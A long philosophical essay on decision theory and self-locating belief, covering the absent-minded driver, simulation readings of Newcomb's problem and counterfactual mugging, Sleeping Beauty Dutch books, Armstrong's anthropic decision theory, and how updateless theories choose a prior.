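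The driver could instead divide the probability of each trip equally among the exits on it. One trip in three ends at the first exit and the other two include both exits, so the first exit gets a credence of 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Continuing is then worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 and leaving is worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, so the driver would want to continue every time. Piccione and Rubinstein also considered this way of forming beliefs reasonable, although their solution does not hold under it.

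But it suits an EDT driver, who treats his choice as evidence of what he does at both exits. The table shows the probability of continuing that each kind of driver settles on and his average payoff per trip.

| | Credence in proportion to exits met | Each trip's probability divided among its exits |
|---|---|---|
| CDT: only the present act changes | 0.67, averaging 1.33 | 0.74, averaging 1.32 |
| EDT: the same rule at both exits | 0.53, averaging 1.28 | 0.67, averaging 1.33 |

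An EDT driver who uses proportional credence counts every long trip twice, once for each exit. If he instead divides the probability of each trip among its exits, he removes the double counting and gets the same calculation he made in the bar. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) treats the two successful pairings of credence and decision theory as the natural alternatives to choosing a plan in advance. We can't tell from the driver's case alone which credence is correct, since each works with one decision theory and fails with the other.

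### Why CDT accepts the best policy

The driver is an instance of a general result. Take any agent that acts at several moments it can't tell apart, and shift its policy slightly towards some act a. The rate at which its average payoff begins to change is

Σₛ N(s) · G(s, a),

where N(s) is the expected number of times that moment s occurs and G(s, a) is what the agent would gain by doing a just once, at s, and keeping to its policy everywhere else. A CDT agent whose credences are proportional to N(s) works out the same sum, divided by the expected number of moments. If the sum were positive for some act, a small shift towards that act would improve the policy, so the policy could not have been the best one. A CDT agent with these credences will therefore never find a reason to depart from the best policy.

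For the driver, continuing beats leaving by (4 − 6p) / (1 + p). The numerator is the rate at which the plan's value rises with p, and the denominator is the number of exits he expects to meet. The difference is zero only at p = 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every best policy is stable in this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) gave a sharper result, that a policy is stable exactly when the sum above is zero or negative for every act. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates both. For these results, the expected number of moments must be finite. Every instance of the agent must follow the same policy, want the same things and randomise independently of the others, and moments may be linked only through those instances.

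The agent must also be able to randomise, because otherwise a CDT driver has no stable plan. The best plan without randomising is to continue at every exit, which is worth 1. But a driver following that plan would think any exit he reached was equally likely to be the first or the second, and leaving would then be worth 2. If he planned to leave instead, any exit he reached would have to be the first, so he should continue.

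### Stable policies that are not the best

The result doesn't hold in reverse. Suppose you will wake twice, with no memory at the second awakening of the first, and choose A or B each time. You get 2 for choosing A both times, 1 for choosing B both times and nothing for choosing one of each. You should choose A. But if you expect to choose B at the other awakening, A gets you nothing and B gets you 1, so always choosing B is stable too. Choosing A with probability 1/3 each time is also stable, because it makes both acts worth 2/3, yet it is the worst policy available.

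Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which the two choices look different. A person who forgets their first choice can still get stuck with the inferior of two matching pairs of choices, because changing either choice alone makes things worse. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend the approach to games with several players and prove that every finite game has at least one stable policy, or equilibrium, of this kind.

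A CDT agent could choose the stable policy with the highest average payoff. But this means evaluating whole policies, and an agent willing to do that doesn't need credences about where it is.

### Being inside the forecast

Several writers, including the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal, have applied the idea to predictors. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its forecast by running a simulation of you, the simulated person also sees two boxes and wonders what to do. You can't tell whether you are that person. Cooper and colleagues work out what CDT recommends if you think both equally likely. In the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. In reality, it costs you $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by

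0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

They also model a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. It tosses a coin, fills the opaque box at random after heads, and simulates you after tails. You make a real choice after either result and a simulated one only after tails, so a third of the choices are simulated. Taking one box is now better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. Multiplying this by the average number of choices, 1.5, gives $499,000, which is the gap between the expected values of the one-box policy ($750,000) and the two-box policy ($251,000).

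In counterfactual mugging, suppose that after heads Omega runs a simulation in which it tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for $100. It pays the real you $10,000 if the simulated you agrees. After tails, it simply asks. You hear the request once whichever way the coin lands, so when you hear it you should give even odds to being in the simulation. If you are, paying earns $10,000 for the real you; if you aren't, it costs $100. Paying is worth

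0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

the same figure as before the toss. This time an updating CDT agent has reached it after hearing the request. The number of simulations makes no difference to the verdict. If Omega ran a thousand and let one of them, picked at random, decide the prize, you would be almost sure that you were in a simulation, but your choice there would have only one chance in a thousand of mattering.

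Unlike the arguments from other worlds, this one applies even to an agent who updates and cares only about what is real. The heads branch matters to the agent because the agent might be in it. The argument therefore fails if the agent is certain that the coin landed tails. Nesov's Omega never lies, but the argument requires it to tell a simulated person that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. A defender has to say either that false statements made inside a simulation don't count as lies, or that people can rely on Omega's honesty only if they already know they aren't in a simulation.

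The trading program that has been under threat from a blackmailer since its first moment also gets a reason to refuse. Suppose the blackmailer first simulates the program's response to the demand, and releases the virus only if the simulated program pays. If the program expects to pay, it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real thing. If it is the simulation, refusing prevents the virus's release and saves the real program $100 million. If it is the real program and the virus does $150 million in damage, refusing costs $50 million more than paying. On average, refusing is better by $25 million.

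Bomb has the same structure with different stakes. Suppose the predictor runs one accurate simulation of you seeing a bomb in Left, and death is as bad for you as losing D dollars. If you expect to take Left, the real you will practically never see a bomb, so you must be the simulation and Left is safe. If you expect to take Right, you are as likely to be real as simulated. Taking Left would then be equally likely to save you $100 or cost you D − 100 dollars, so you will stay with Right if D is more than 200. Both policies are therefore stable. CDT permits the best policy, which is taking Left, but does not lead an agent to it, since someone who has always expected to take Right can keep doing so without making any mistake by CDT's standard.

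### Twins and predictors that run no simulation

Many predictors don't simulate anybody, and Cooper and colleagues ask how far the method extends to them. They represent each predictor or twin as a *dependant*, whose behaviour is a function of the agent's policy, and ask whether simulating the agent could reproduce that function.

In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each choose whether to cooperate, and Theodora has to choose twice, with no memory in between. Dorothea gets 3 if everyone cooperates, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both twins defect and 0 if only Theodora does. For Theodora to count as cooperating, she has to cooperate both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability

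1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea can picture this as Theodora running three simulations of her, then copying the majority with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite otherwise. Two awakenings with three simulations each make six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she assigns probability 1/7 to being the real one. With those beliefs, CDT accepts cooperating with probability 0.88, which is the best policy and averages about 2.19. It also accepts always defecting, which averages 2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36, which is the worst policy.

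An exact imitation of this kind is possible only if the function can be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients. For any other continuous function, Cooper and colleagues use simulations that approximate it more and more closely. They prove that some sequence of the policies CDT accepts in these approximations converges to the best policies.

Their last method, *Generalised Generalised Thirding*, doesn't need simulations. It requires only that the function be differentiable, meaning roughly that it has no jumps or corners. The method weights each dependant by how strongly it responds to small changes in the agent's policy. The agent's credence in being that dependant is proportional to this weight times the expected number of times the dependant acts. The agent also has beliefs about what its act would cause if it were that dependant. They prove that CDT, given these beliefs,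 accepts a policy exactly when shifting the policy towards any act would change its average payoff at an initial rate that is zero or negative. Every best policy meets this condition, but a worse policy can meet it too.

The 75% predictor shows how this works. One permissible choice of weights makes you give even odds to being the prediction itself, and believe that choosing one box there raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%. One-boxing is then better by

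0.5 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $249,500.

On the earlier model, the credence in being simulated was 1/3. Infinitely many other assignments would work as well, so it is hard to regard the numbers as beliefs about where one is. Someone who wonders whether they are in a simulation can ask how many simulations there are, but nobody can discover whether the right credence in being a prediction is 1/2 or 1/3. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies. The theorem therefore shows which beliefs would lead an agent using CDT to accept the best policy, but not that those beliefs are true.

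They do offer one reason for holding such beliefs. Perhaps whether you identify with something should depend only on how it behaves, so anything certain to act as you do might as well be you. That is plausible for a detailed model of your reasoning, but much less so for the impression a driver forms when she reads the hitchhiker's face in the desert. Her impression doesn't include anyone standing in town deciding whether to pay, so when he makes that decision, he can be sure he isn't part of it. The simulation argument therefore gives an agent a reason to pay Omega but not the driver, although most people find paying the driver much easier to accept.

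Even a real simulation may not leave you unsure whether you are the one being simulated. If twins wear shoes of different colours, each can see which one she is, and ordinary self-locating uncertainty no longer connects them. Cooper and colleagues restore the connection by letting an agent give some credence to being a dependant whose observations differ from its own, but this requires the agent to set aside evidence that an updater would normally use.

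The "best policy" in these theorems is also best by EDT's standard, which counts whatever the agent's policy is evidence for. CDT's standard can differ. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, committing to two boxes is better by CDT's standard. The method makes a CDT agent take one box even then, and a causal theorist could fairly say that the method changes CDT's verdict by putting the evidential connection into the agent's beliefs.

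Cooper and colleagues prove that every version of the approach fails on some problems where the dependence is discontinuous, as it is with a predictor who treats the slightest chance of two-boxing as a certainty. In at least one such problem, CDT rejects the only best policy whatever the agent believes about its location, as long as those beliefs meet two modest conditions: the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being at a moment that can't occur. Cooper and colleagues also show that the results can fail when the copies' random choices are correlated.

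### Simulations that look after themselves

All these calculations assume that the simulated agent wants the real one to have the money. The simulated you in counterfactual mugging has no bank account and may stop existing once it has answered. If you care only about what happens to whoever is having your present experiences, paying gains you nothing in the simulation and costs you $100 outside it. With even odds of being in the simulation, you lose $50 on average by paying, and in Newcomb's problem you lose $500 on average by taking one box.

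One can reply that a simulation accurate enough to forecast your choice must share your desires, and that you want money for a particular person with a name and a past. If the simulated you also wants money for that person, the calculation still holds. But if your desire is for money for *me*, then each instance with that desire wants the money for itself. Cooper and colleagues give the agent a single utility function over final outcomes, which cannot represent this second kind of desire. An agent with such a desire could be quite unsure whether it was real and still refuse to pay.

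## What if the situation settles how many observers there are?

The absent-minded driver's plan affected how many exits he met. In other problems, chance determines how many people, or how many moments of one person's life, share the same evidence. An agent that updates gives extra weight to the possibilities in which many people or moments share its evidence, and it can easily count that weight twice.

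The clearest example was devised by a LessWrong commenter called Psy-Kosh and involves no copies, amnesia or predictors. In the version given in *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem*, ten people who want to help the same charity wait in separate rooms while someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one of them, picked at random, becomes a "decider", and if it lands tails, nine do. Each person learns only whether they themselves are a decider. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the charity gets nothing if the deciders disagree.

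| | Heads, one decider | Tails, nine deciders | Average beforehand | Average for a decider who updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say yea | $100 | $1,000 | $550 | $910 |
| All say nay | $700 | $700 | $700 | $700 |

Before the toss, all ten would agree to say nay. Then one of them, Charlie, learns that he is a decider. This was nine times as likely after tails as after heads, so he becomes 90% confident of tails. He expects any other deciders to give the same answer as he does, so yea seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, and he says yea. Every other decider does the same, and the charity receives an average of $550 instead of $700.

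### Where the reversal comes from

Charlie is right to be 90% confident of tails, and he is probably right that the others will say what he says. By the group's standard, his mistake is in how he combines the two. One commenter imagined an outsider who opens one of the ten doors at random and then answers for everybody. If the outsider finds a decider, saying yea really is worth $910. Otherwise the outsider says nay, which is worth $700. This procedure averages 0.5 × $910 + 0.5 × $700 = $805, more than the ten can get by agreeing on either answer.

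Charlie's reasoning would be just as good if the others said yea only when he was a decider. But they don't know whether he is. If they reason as he does, they also say yea when he isn't chosen, and the probability of tails is then only 10%. In those cases yea is worth 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190. Charlie is a decider half the time, and the average of $910 and $190 is the original $550. He leaves out the $190 because he knows he isn't in one of those cases.

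Dividing responsibility for the donation among the deciders also removes the reversal. Charlie credits himself with a ninth of the donation after tails and all of it after heads. Yea is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and nay is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. Multiplying these values by five, the average number of deciders, gives $550 and $700 again. In a commenter's version, each decider actually receives an equal share of the money and passes it on to the charity.

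This accounting is correct, because the shares add up to what the charity gets. But Charlie wants the charity to have the money and doesn't mind who gets the credit. Someone who already evaluates whole policies can use the shares to calculate the right total, but the shares don't give Charlie a new reason to care less about the donation when eight other people helped to cause it.

CDT doesn't need the shares, because a CDT decider holds the other answers fixed. If Charlie expects the others to say nay, nay is worth $700 to him and yea only $10. If he expects them to say yea, yea is worth $910 and nay $70. Both policies are therefore stable, so CDT permits the better one but doesn't favor it over the other.

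### Sleeping Beauty's bets

The best-known problem of this kind is Sleeping Beauty, which the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

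*Halfers* say 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin. *Thirders* say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Long-run frequencies can't settle the matter, because heads would still come up in half of the experiments.

These answers reflect two general rules. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), an observer should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who might exist. If we count each awakening as an observer, SIA makes Beauty a thirder. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), an observer should keep the ordinary probability of each world and reason as if they were randomly selected from the observers who exist in that world. If we count only awakenings in the experiment, SSA makes her a halfer.

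Suppose that at each awakening someone offers Beauty a bet that wins her $1 if the coin landed tails and costs her $3 if it landed heads. She gets the offer twice after tails. The expected value of always accepting is 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $3 = −$0.50, so the best policy is to refuse. The last column of the table shows how large the loss on heads must be before each kind of Beauty stops accepting.

| | Value of accepting on waking | Choice | Break-even loss |
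|---|---|---|---|
| CDT halfer | 1/2 × $1 − 1/2 × $3 = −$1.00 | Refuse | $1 |
| CDT thirder | 2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $3 = −$0.33 | Refuse | $2 |
| EDT halfer | 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $3 = −$0.50 | Refuse | $2 |
| EDT thirder | 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = +$0.33 | Accept | $4 |
| Best policy | −$0.50 | Refuse | $2 |

An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence of what she does at the other awakening, so she counts her winnings after tails twice. A thirder instead doubles the weight of tails. Doing exactly one of these gives the correct break-even loss of $2. The EDT thirder does both and accepts a bet that loses 50 cents on average. The CDT halfer does neither, so she refuses this bet, but she would also refuse one that risked $1.50 on heads, even though accepting it every time would gain her 25 cents on average.

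A bookmaker can turn these mistakes into certain losses. If the EDT thirder also takes an even bet of $2.50 on heads on Sunday, she ends up 50 cents poorer whichever way the coin lands. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*, and Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against halfers in 2004. Beauty pays 15 on Sunday for a ticket worth 30 after tails, and at each awakening she pays 10 for a ticket worth 20 after heads. If she buys every ticket, she loses 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. A CDT halfer is indifferent at these prices, but would buy if they were slightly lower. An EDT halfer refuses the tickets offered at the awakenings, because she expects buying them to gain her 10 after heads and lose her 20 after tails.

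R. Briggs proved in 2010 that CDT thirders and EDT halfers are both safe from Dutch books in Sleeping Beauty and many of its variants. The same pairings of decision theory and credence suited the absent-minded driver. We therefore can't use betting behaviour to determine which credence is correct unless we have first chosen a decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the problem, so Hitchcock's bets don't count against them. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* describes a related betting game as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which, according to EDT, a player whose partner is a clone should not gamble.

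### A Beauty who loses by either credence

The proof has a gap that matters for EDT. Conitzer (2015) points out in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that Briggs assumed Beauty always has the same information when she wakes. In Conitzer's variant, she wakes on both days, and two coins determine the colour of her room. The first coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and the second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

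On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her another for 24 that pays 33 if the second coin lands "opposite".

| | White, grey | White, opposite | Black, opposite | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's room | White | White | Black | Black |
| Tuesday's room | Grey | Black | White | Grey |
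| Sunday ticket | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Waking tickets | −24 | +18 | +18 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Three of the four columns include a white room, once each, so halfers and thirders agree that each of these columns has a probability of 1/3. A CDT agent expects the waking ticket to pay 2/3 × 33 = 22, which is less than its price, so she declines. An EDT agent reasons that if she buys here, she would also buy in a black room, because the two cases are symmetrical. She expects to gain 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she buys. Before the experiment, always buying the waking tickets has an expected value of −3.

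By the standard of the best policy, she makes the same error as Charlie. She counts the profits from buying in black rooms but ignores the column in which buying in a black room loses 24, because she has seen a white room and knows she isn't in that column. A different rule for self-locating belief wouldn't help, because halfers and thirders have nothing to disagree about on the usual rules. Conitzer's result does require that buying in a white room be evidence about buying in a black one, but that is hard to deny when only the colour differs.

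### Deciding without a credence

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) proposes that we stop asking what Beauty should believe when she wakes. His anthropic decision theory (ADT) uses the probabilities that an outsider would give, so heads stays at 1/2. It also takes into account what the agent values and the fact that her copies decide alike. In Psy-Kosh's problem it recommends answering nay, because an outsider gives tails a probability of 1/2 and everyone involved wants the charity to have the money.

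Armstrong derives the choices from three principles. First, an agent can commit her later selves to a plan if they will remember it and share her preferences. Second, how a problem arose makes no difference if the people, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. This covers cases where a machine creates one or two people after the toss, so nobody existed earlier to make a plan. Third, two problems should get the same answer if every possible joint decision gives each person the same utility in both. Armstrong concedes that a causal theorist could object to the third principle because it treats the copies' decisions as linked.

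Suppose that at every awakening Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 after tails. If she wants the money for some cause, a price of x is worth

0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should pay up to about 67p. If she cares about the average welfare of her copies, the value is 0.5 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x, and she should pay only up to 50p. The first Beauty bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, although they have the same information and neither has assigned a probability to its being Monday.

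A selfish agent has to decide what counts as herself. Armstrong calls the two possible copies Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, only one of them exists, and it is equally likely to be either. If it lands tails, both exist.

| What Beauty values | Heads, only Beauty (1/4) | Heads, only Snow White (1/4) | Tails, both (1/2) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 67p |
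| Average welfare | −x | −x | 1 − x | 50p |
| Her own physical self | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 67p |
| Whoever is psychologically her, after heads | −x | −x | 1 − x | 50p |

The price can also depend on people other than Beauty's copies. If she cares about the average welfare of her copies and ten other people, she should pay up to about 65p, and this limit approaches 67p as the number of other people grows. Armstrong compares this with a familiar difficulty for SSA, whose probabilities change with the "reference class", the group of observers from which one imagines being picked.

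For agents that are not identical, ADT uses *self-confirming linkings*. A linking is a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents might make, and it is self-confirming if the agents would make it true by believing it. For identical agents, "We will both decide the same way" is self-confirming because both will reason from it to the same act, while "We will decide differently" is not. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility. CDT's assumption that agents choose independently can also be self-confirming, so this property alone doesn't show which linking to adopt. Armstrong claims that ADT secures certain gains, but does not claim that it is the ideal theory of rational choice.

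ADT explains why people with the same evidence might bet differently. But it gives no answer to a Beauty who wonders what day it is, and many people would like one even when nobody is offering them a bet.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised a thought experiment against SIA. In it, physicists think that the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and that the two are equally likely. They plan an experiment to find out, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. The larger universe has a trillion trillion times as many observers, so by SIA he is almost certain to be in it. He would keep betting on it even if the experiment gave strong evidence against it.

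Armstrong supposes that the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger one a trillion trillion. (If each contained one, the effects would cancel, because a larger universe would also make any given observer less likely to be the philosopher.) A selfish philosopher doesn't care what his counterparts win, so he accepts only even odds, and the paradox disappears. If he cares about everyone's total winnings, he will risk up to a trillion trillion dollars to win one, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion philosophers win a dollar each, while in the smaller one only he loses. Armstrong thinks this is no stranger than other cases in which someone maximises expected utility with enormous stakes.

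ADT removes the presumptuous bet for some kinds of selfish philosopher but not others. A philosopher who values only his own physical self, and regards a universe without him as neutral, bets like a thirder in Armstrong's table. By the same calculation, he should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one.

An altruist who follows EDT and also updates by SIA accepts longer odds than any of them. He multiplies the probability of the larger universe by a trillion trillion, then multiplies the winnings there by the same number, so the odds he will accept are the square of those in Bostrom's case.

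Armstrong treats the Doomsday argument in a similar way. According to this argument, being among the first hundred billion or so humans is evidence that there won't be many more, because an early position is less surprising if humanity ends soon. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving, and that survival would make the total population ten times as large. A person who cares about average welfare chooses between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. The coin coupon is worth 5.5 times as much to them, because it sometimes pays in the smaller population, where £1 raises the average more. They bet as if they expected extinction, but only because they value average welfare.

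### When the choice affects whether the chooser exists

So far the coin has determined how many observers there are. Benja Fallenstein describes a case in which the agent's policy affects whether the person facing the choice exists. Omega wakes you in the year 2100 and may give you a button that will hurt you if you press it. You get the button only if humanity is flourishing and Omega predicted that you would press it, or if humanity is extinct and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. Otherwise Omega wakes you but gives you no button.

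Suppose that flourishing and extinction were equally likely, that Omega is right 99% of the time, and that you value a flourishing humanity at 1,000 and pressing at −1.

| Policy | Chance of getting the button | Chance that humanity survived, given the button | Value given the button | Value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 50% | 99% | 989 | 499.5 |
| Don't press | 50% | 1% | 10 | 500 |

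Humanity's fate doesn't depend on you, and a policy of pressing the button only adds a chance of being hurt. Yet if you update on having the button separately for each policy, pressing seems to save humanity. Fallenstein concluded that trying to update is hopeless in general and that one should evaluate policies under the prior.

The case supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. It has the same structure as XOR blackmail, with extinction in place of termites, so a CDT agent can update on having the button and still refuse to press it.

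A more extreme case, in which Omega creates an agent only if it infallibly predicts that the agent will press a button, is harder for every agent that updates. An agent that has updated on its own existence has ruled out the world in which Omega never creates it. As in Fallenstein's treatment of the hitchhiker, the agent can consider that world again only by giving it a fixed value, and the agent's choice then depends on that value.

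### In defence of the thirder who loses

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* accepts that an EDT thirder takes both bets in a Dutch book but denies that this shows a mistake. Its author defends SIA and a version of SSA that counts every moment of experience, since either can lead an EDT agent into such bets. If Beauty can commit on Sunday, she has nothing to update on yet, so she commits to refusing the waking bet and loses nothing. If she can't, she has to decide about a single bet when she wakes. She then thinks tails is likely and expects to decide the same way at both awakenings. Refusing would not return her to her position on Sunday, and in the paper's words, the world where the coin landed otherwise "simply doesn't exist".

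Her calculation is also correct as an average over awakenings. If we take many experiments and count Beauty's total winnings from each one once for every awakening in it, the average is +$0.33. If we count each experiment only once, the average is −$0.50. Train passengers and train companies disagree about crowding for the same reason, since most passengers can be on full trains even when most trains are half empty. A Beauty who goes through the experiment every week will lose an average of $0.50 a week in the long run. The defender can accept this and say that it is why she should commit herself on Sunday if she can.

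A more general complaint is that critics of the EDT thirder often assume a rule for updating is worth having only if it leads to good bets. By that standard, Beauty should give heads 1/3 if she accepts CDT and 1/2 if she accepts EDT. Her confidence in heads would then change if a paper on Newcomb's problem persuaded her to switch theories, and it might also have to change if she stopped caring about her other awakenings. The defender finds this bizarre, because how confident Beauty should be about the coin has nothing to do with how she ought to act or whom she cares about.

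This seems right about belief in general, though not everyone separates the two. Schwarz has suggested that the answer to one variant of Sleeping Beauty might depend on whether we use EDT or CDT to assess a choice between updating rules.

The defender also offers a reason for updating that has nothing to do with bets. The probability that I would observe x if the world were w is

P(I exist | w) × (observers in w who see x) / (all observers in w).

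If I was certain to exist in either world, the probability depends on the share of observers who see x, which is the SSA rule. If my chance of existing was proportional to the number of observers, that number cancels and leaves the count of observers who see x, which is SIA. When Beauty's awakenings are a tiny part of all the experience in the world, both rules roughly double the weight of tails. The weak point is that it is hard to say how likely I was to exist, and a halfer can reply that I couldn't have been anyone else, so I wasn't picked at random from the possible observers.

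An agent that refuses to update can also make bad bets. Conitzer's coloured rooms are one example, and the defender gives another. God tosses a coin to decide how many of the ten people in a room get red jackets. After tails they all do, and after heads only one does, picked at random. Everyone with a red jacket may take a bet that wins $5 after heads and loses $1 after tails. You have a red jacket, and you keep your credence in heads at 1/2 because somebody was bound to get one. If you think the others' choices are independent of yours, or don't care about their money, you expect to gain 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2. Before the toss, though, a policy of accepting was worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 to each person. An agent that gave heads a probability of 1/11 would have refused the bet.

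The example works against people who recommend a credence of 1/2 for the good bets it produces, but it doesn't affect ADT or UDT, which evaluate the policy directly and don't use that credence.

In the comments, Wei Dai raised a different worry. Agents that foresee such problems would rewrite themselves to stop updating, and their successors would inherit the change, so nearly all the thinking in the universe might eventually be updateless. He thought it would be odd if anthropic updating were correct and almost nobody did it. The post's author answered that those agents would refuse to update because their predecessors had bound them to, and that he has no such predecessor. This reply is consistent, and it leaves him free to bind himself now against bets he may meet later.

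## From which earlier point of view should a policy be judged?

An updateless theory judges a policy using probabilities that leave out what the agent has observed. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, an online post, raises the question of where the two 0.5s in the usual calculation come from. The coin has already landed when Omega speaks, so the 0.5s must describe someone's knowledge before the toss rather than the coin's current state. An updateless theory therefore has to specify whose knowledge it uses, and from what time.

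### A second being

The choice of earlier point of view matters if you might have met No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Paying Omega is the better policy only if, from that point of view, No-mega was less than 0.495 times as likely as Omega. This holds however improbable both beings were, because only the ratio matters.

Suppose an agent once thought No-mega a thousand times as likely as Omega. If it updates, then after meeting Omega it can be almost sure that Omega is the one that exists, and the old odds stop mattering. People who start with different priors often come to agree in this way. For an updateless agent, the old odds always matter, because No-mega pays according to what the agent would do in front of Omega, and the agent's policy for that meeting is the same whichever being exists.

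Defenders of paying reply that a Yes-mega, who rewards people for being willing to pay Omega, is just as likely as No-mega, so their effects cancel and Omega's own offer decides the matter. They also argue that No-mega is more complicated than Omega, because a description of No-mega has to include Omega's offer and then add something. Under a *simplicity prior*, each extra binary digit in a description halves the probability of what it describes. One extra digit would make No-mega half as likely as Omega, which is still slightly too likely for paying to be the better policy, but two extra digits would make paying better.

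Both replies depend on a view about which priors are reasonable. UDT doesn't determine whether to pay in counterfactual mugging without a prior, whereas a CDT agent refuses on any prior that lets it learn that the coin landed tails. The prior matters especially in rare problems, because the less likely a problem is, the more easily another possibility can outweigh it.

### Whose probabilities?

The most natural choice is the agent's own earlier beliefs. This works well for the hitchhiker, who wanted to be someone who would pay while he was still in the desert. But an agent has held different beliefs at different times. Suppose you hear of Omega's deal on Sunday, Omega tosses the coin on Monday, you learn on Tuesday that it landed tails, and on Wednesday Omega asks for $100. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 judged by what you knew on Sunday, but it loses you $100 judged by what you knew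 on Tuesday night. Someone who prefers to judge from Sunday needs a reason other than that paying still looked good then.

Earlier opinions can also be mistaken. If a friend lied to you last week and convinced you that No-mega was everywhere, then by last week's credences you should refuse Omega, even though you have since discovered the lie.

Judging a policy from the start of the agent's life avoids having to choose a day. Cohesive decision theory does something similar by scoring strategies with initial credences. But a newborn has no credences about coins, and a program's initial credences may be an accident of design. Suppose a coin has already landed tails and two programs are about to face Omega. A programmer wrote the result into the first program's code, and the second program reads it from a file one second after it starts. The first should refuse and the second should pay if each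 is judged by its initial credences, although both now know the same things and have the same choice.

Meacham's alternative, an ideal prior that an agent ought to have without any evidence, would treat the two programs alike. But it requires a rule for assigning probabilities in complete ignorance, and the familiar rules are unreliable. The principle of indifference gives equal probability to possibilities that we have no reason to distinguish. If the list contains only Omega and No-mega, refusing has the higher expected payoff, $5,000 against $2,475. If we add Yes-mega, paying has the higher one, about $4,983 against $3,333. A simplicity prior similarly depends on the language we write the descriptions in. An agent that follows its own earlier judgement is at least being loyal to itself, but it is harder to see why it should defer to an ideal prior, which no one has ever held.

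The usual calculation avoids these problems by leaving out only how the coin landed. It keeps everything else, including that Omega exists and has made this offer. Nesov's agent never has this state of knowledge, because it hears about the deal only after the toss. The table shows how the verdict changes with what the imagined judge of the policy knows.

| What the judge knows | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
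|---|---|---|
| Omega has come, but not how the coin landed | $4,950 | $0 |
| Omega has come and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 |
| One of Omega and No-mega has come, each equally likely | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| One of them has come, and Omega was four times as likely | $3,960 | $2,000 |

Defenders of paying get the answer they want if the agent forgets only the result of the toss, but they have chosen what it forgets. They could say that the agent should follow the part of itself that it shares with its counterpart after heads, since that part can act for both of them. This reasoning suits someone who already wants to coordinate with the counterpart. An agent that knows the coin landed tails and wants only its own money will see that following this less informed self costs it $100.

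### When the coin is a digit of π

Deciding what to forget is even harder if the fact is mathematical. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) replaces the coin with the parity of the trillionth digit of π. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even, and if it is odd, gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had it been even. To rule out a trick, Omega could let the agent choose the digit before explaining the game. An agent that has not calculated the digit gives each parity a probability of one half, so the expected value of a policy of paying is again $4,950.

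Standard theories do not allow that probability of one half. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) note in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that these theories assume the agent can perform every relevant computation (*logical omniscience*). Such an agent was never unsure about any digit of π. So if the ideal prior is a perfect reasoner's, then according to that prior the agent should pay after an ordinary coin toss but refuse when Omega uses a digit of π.

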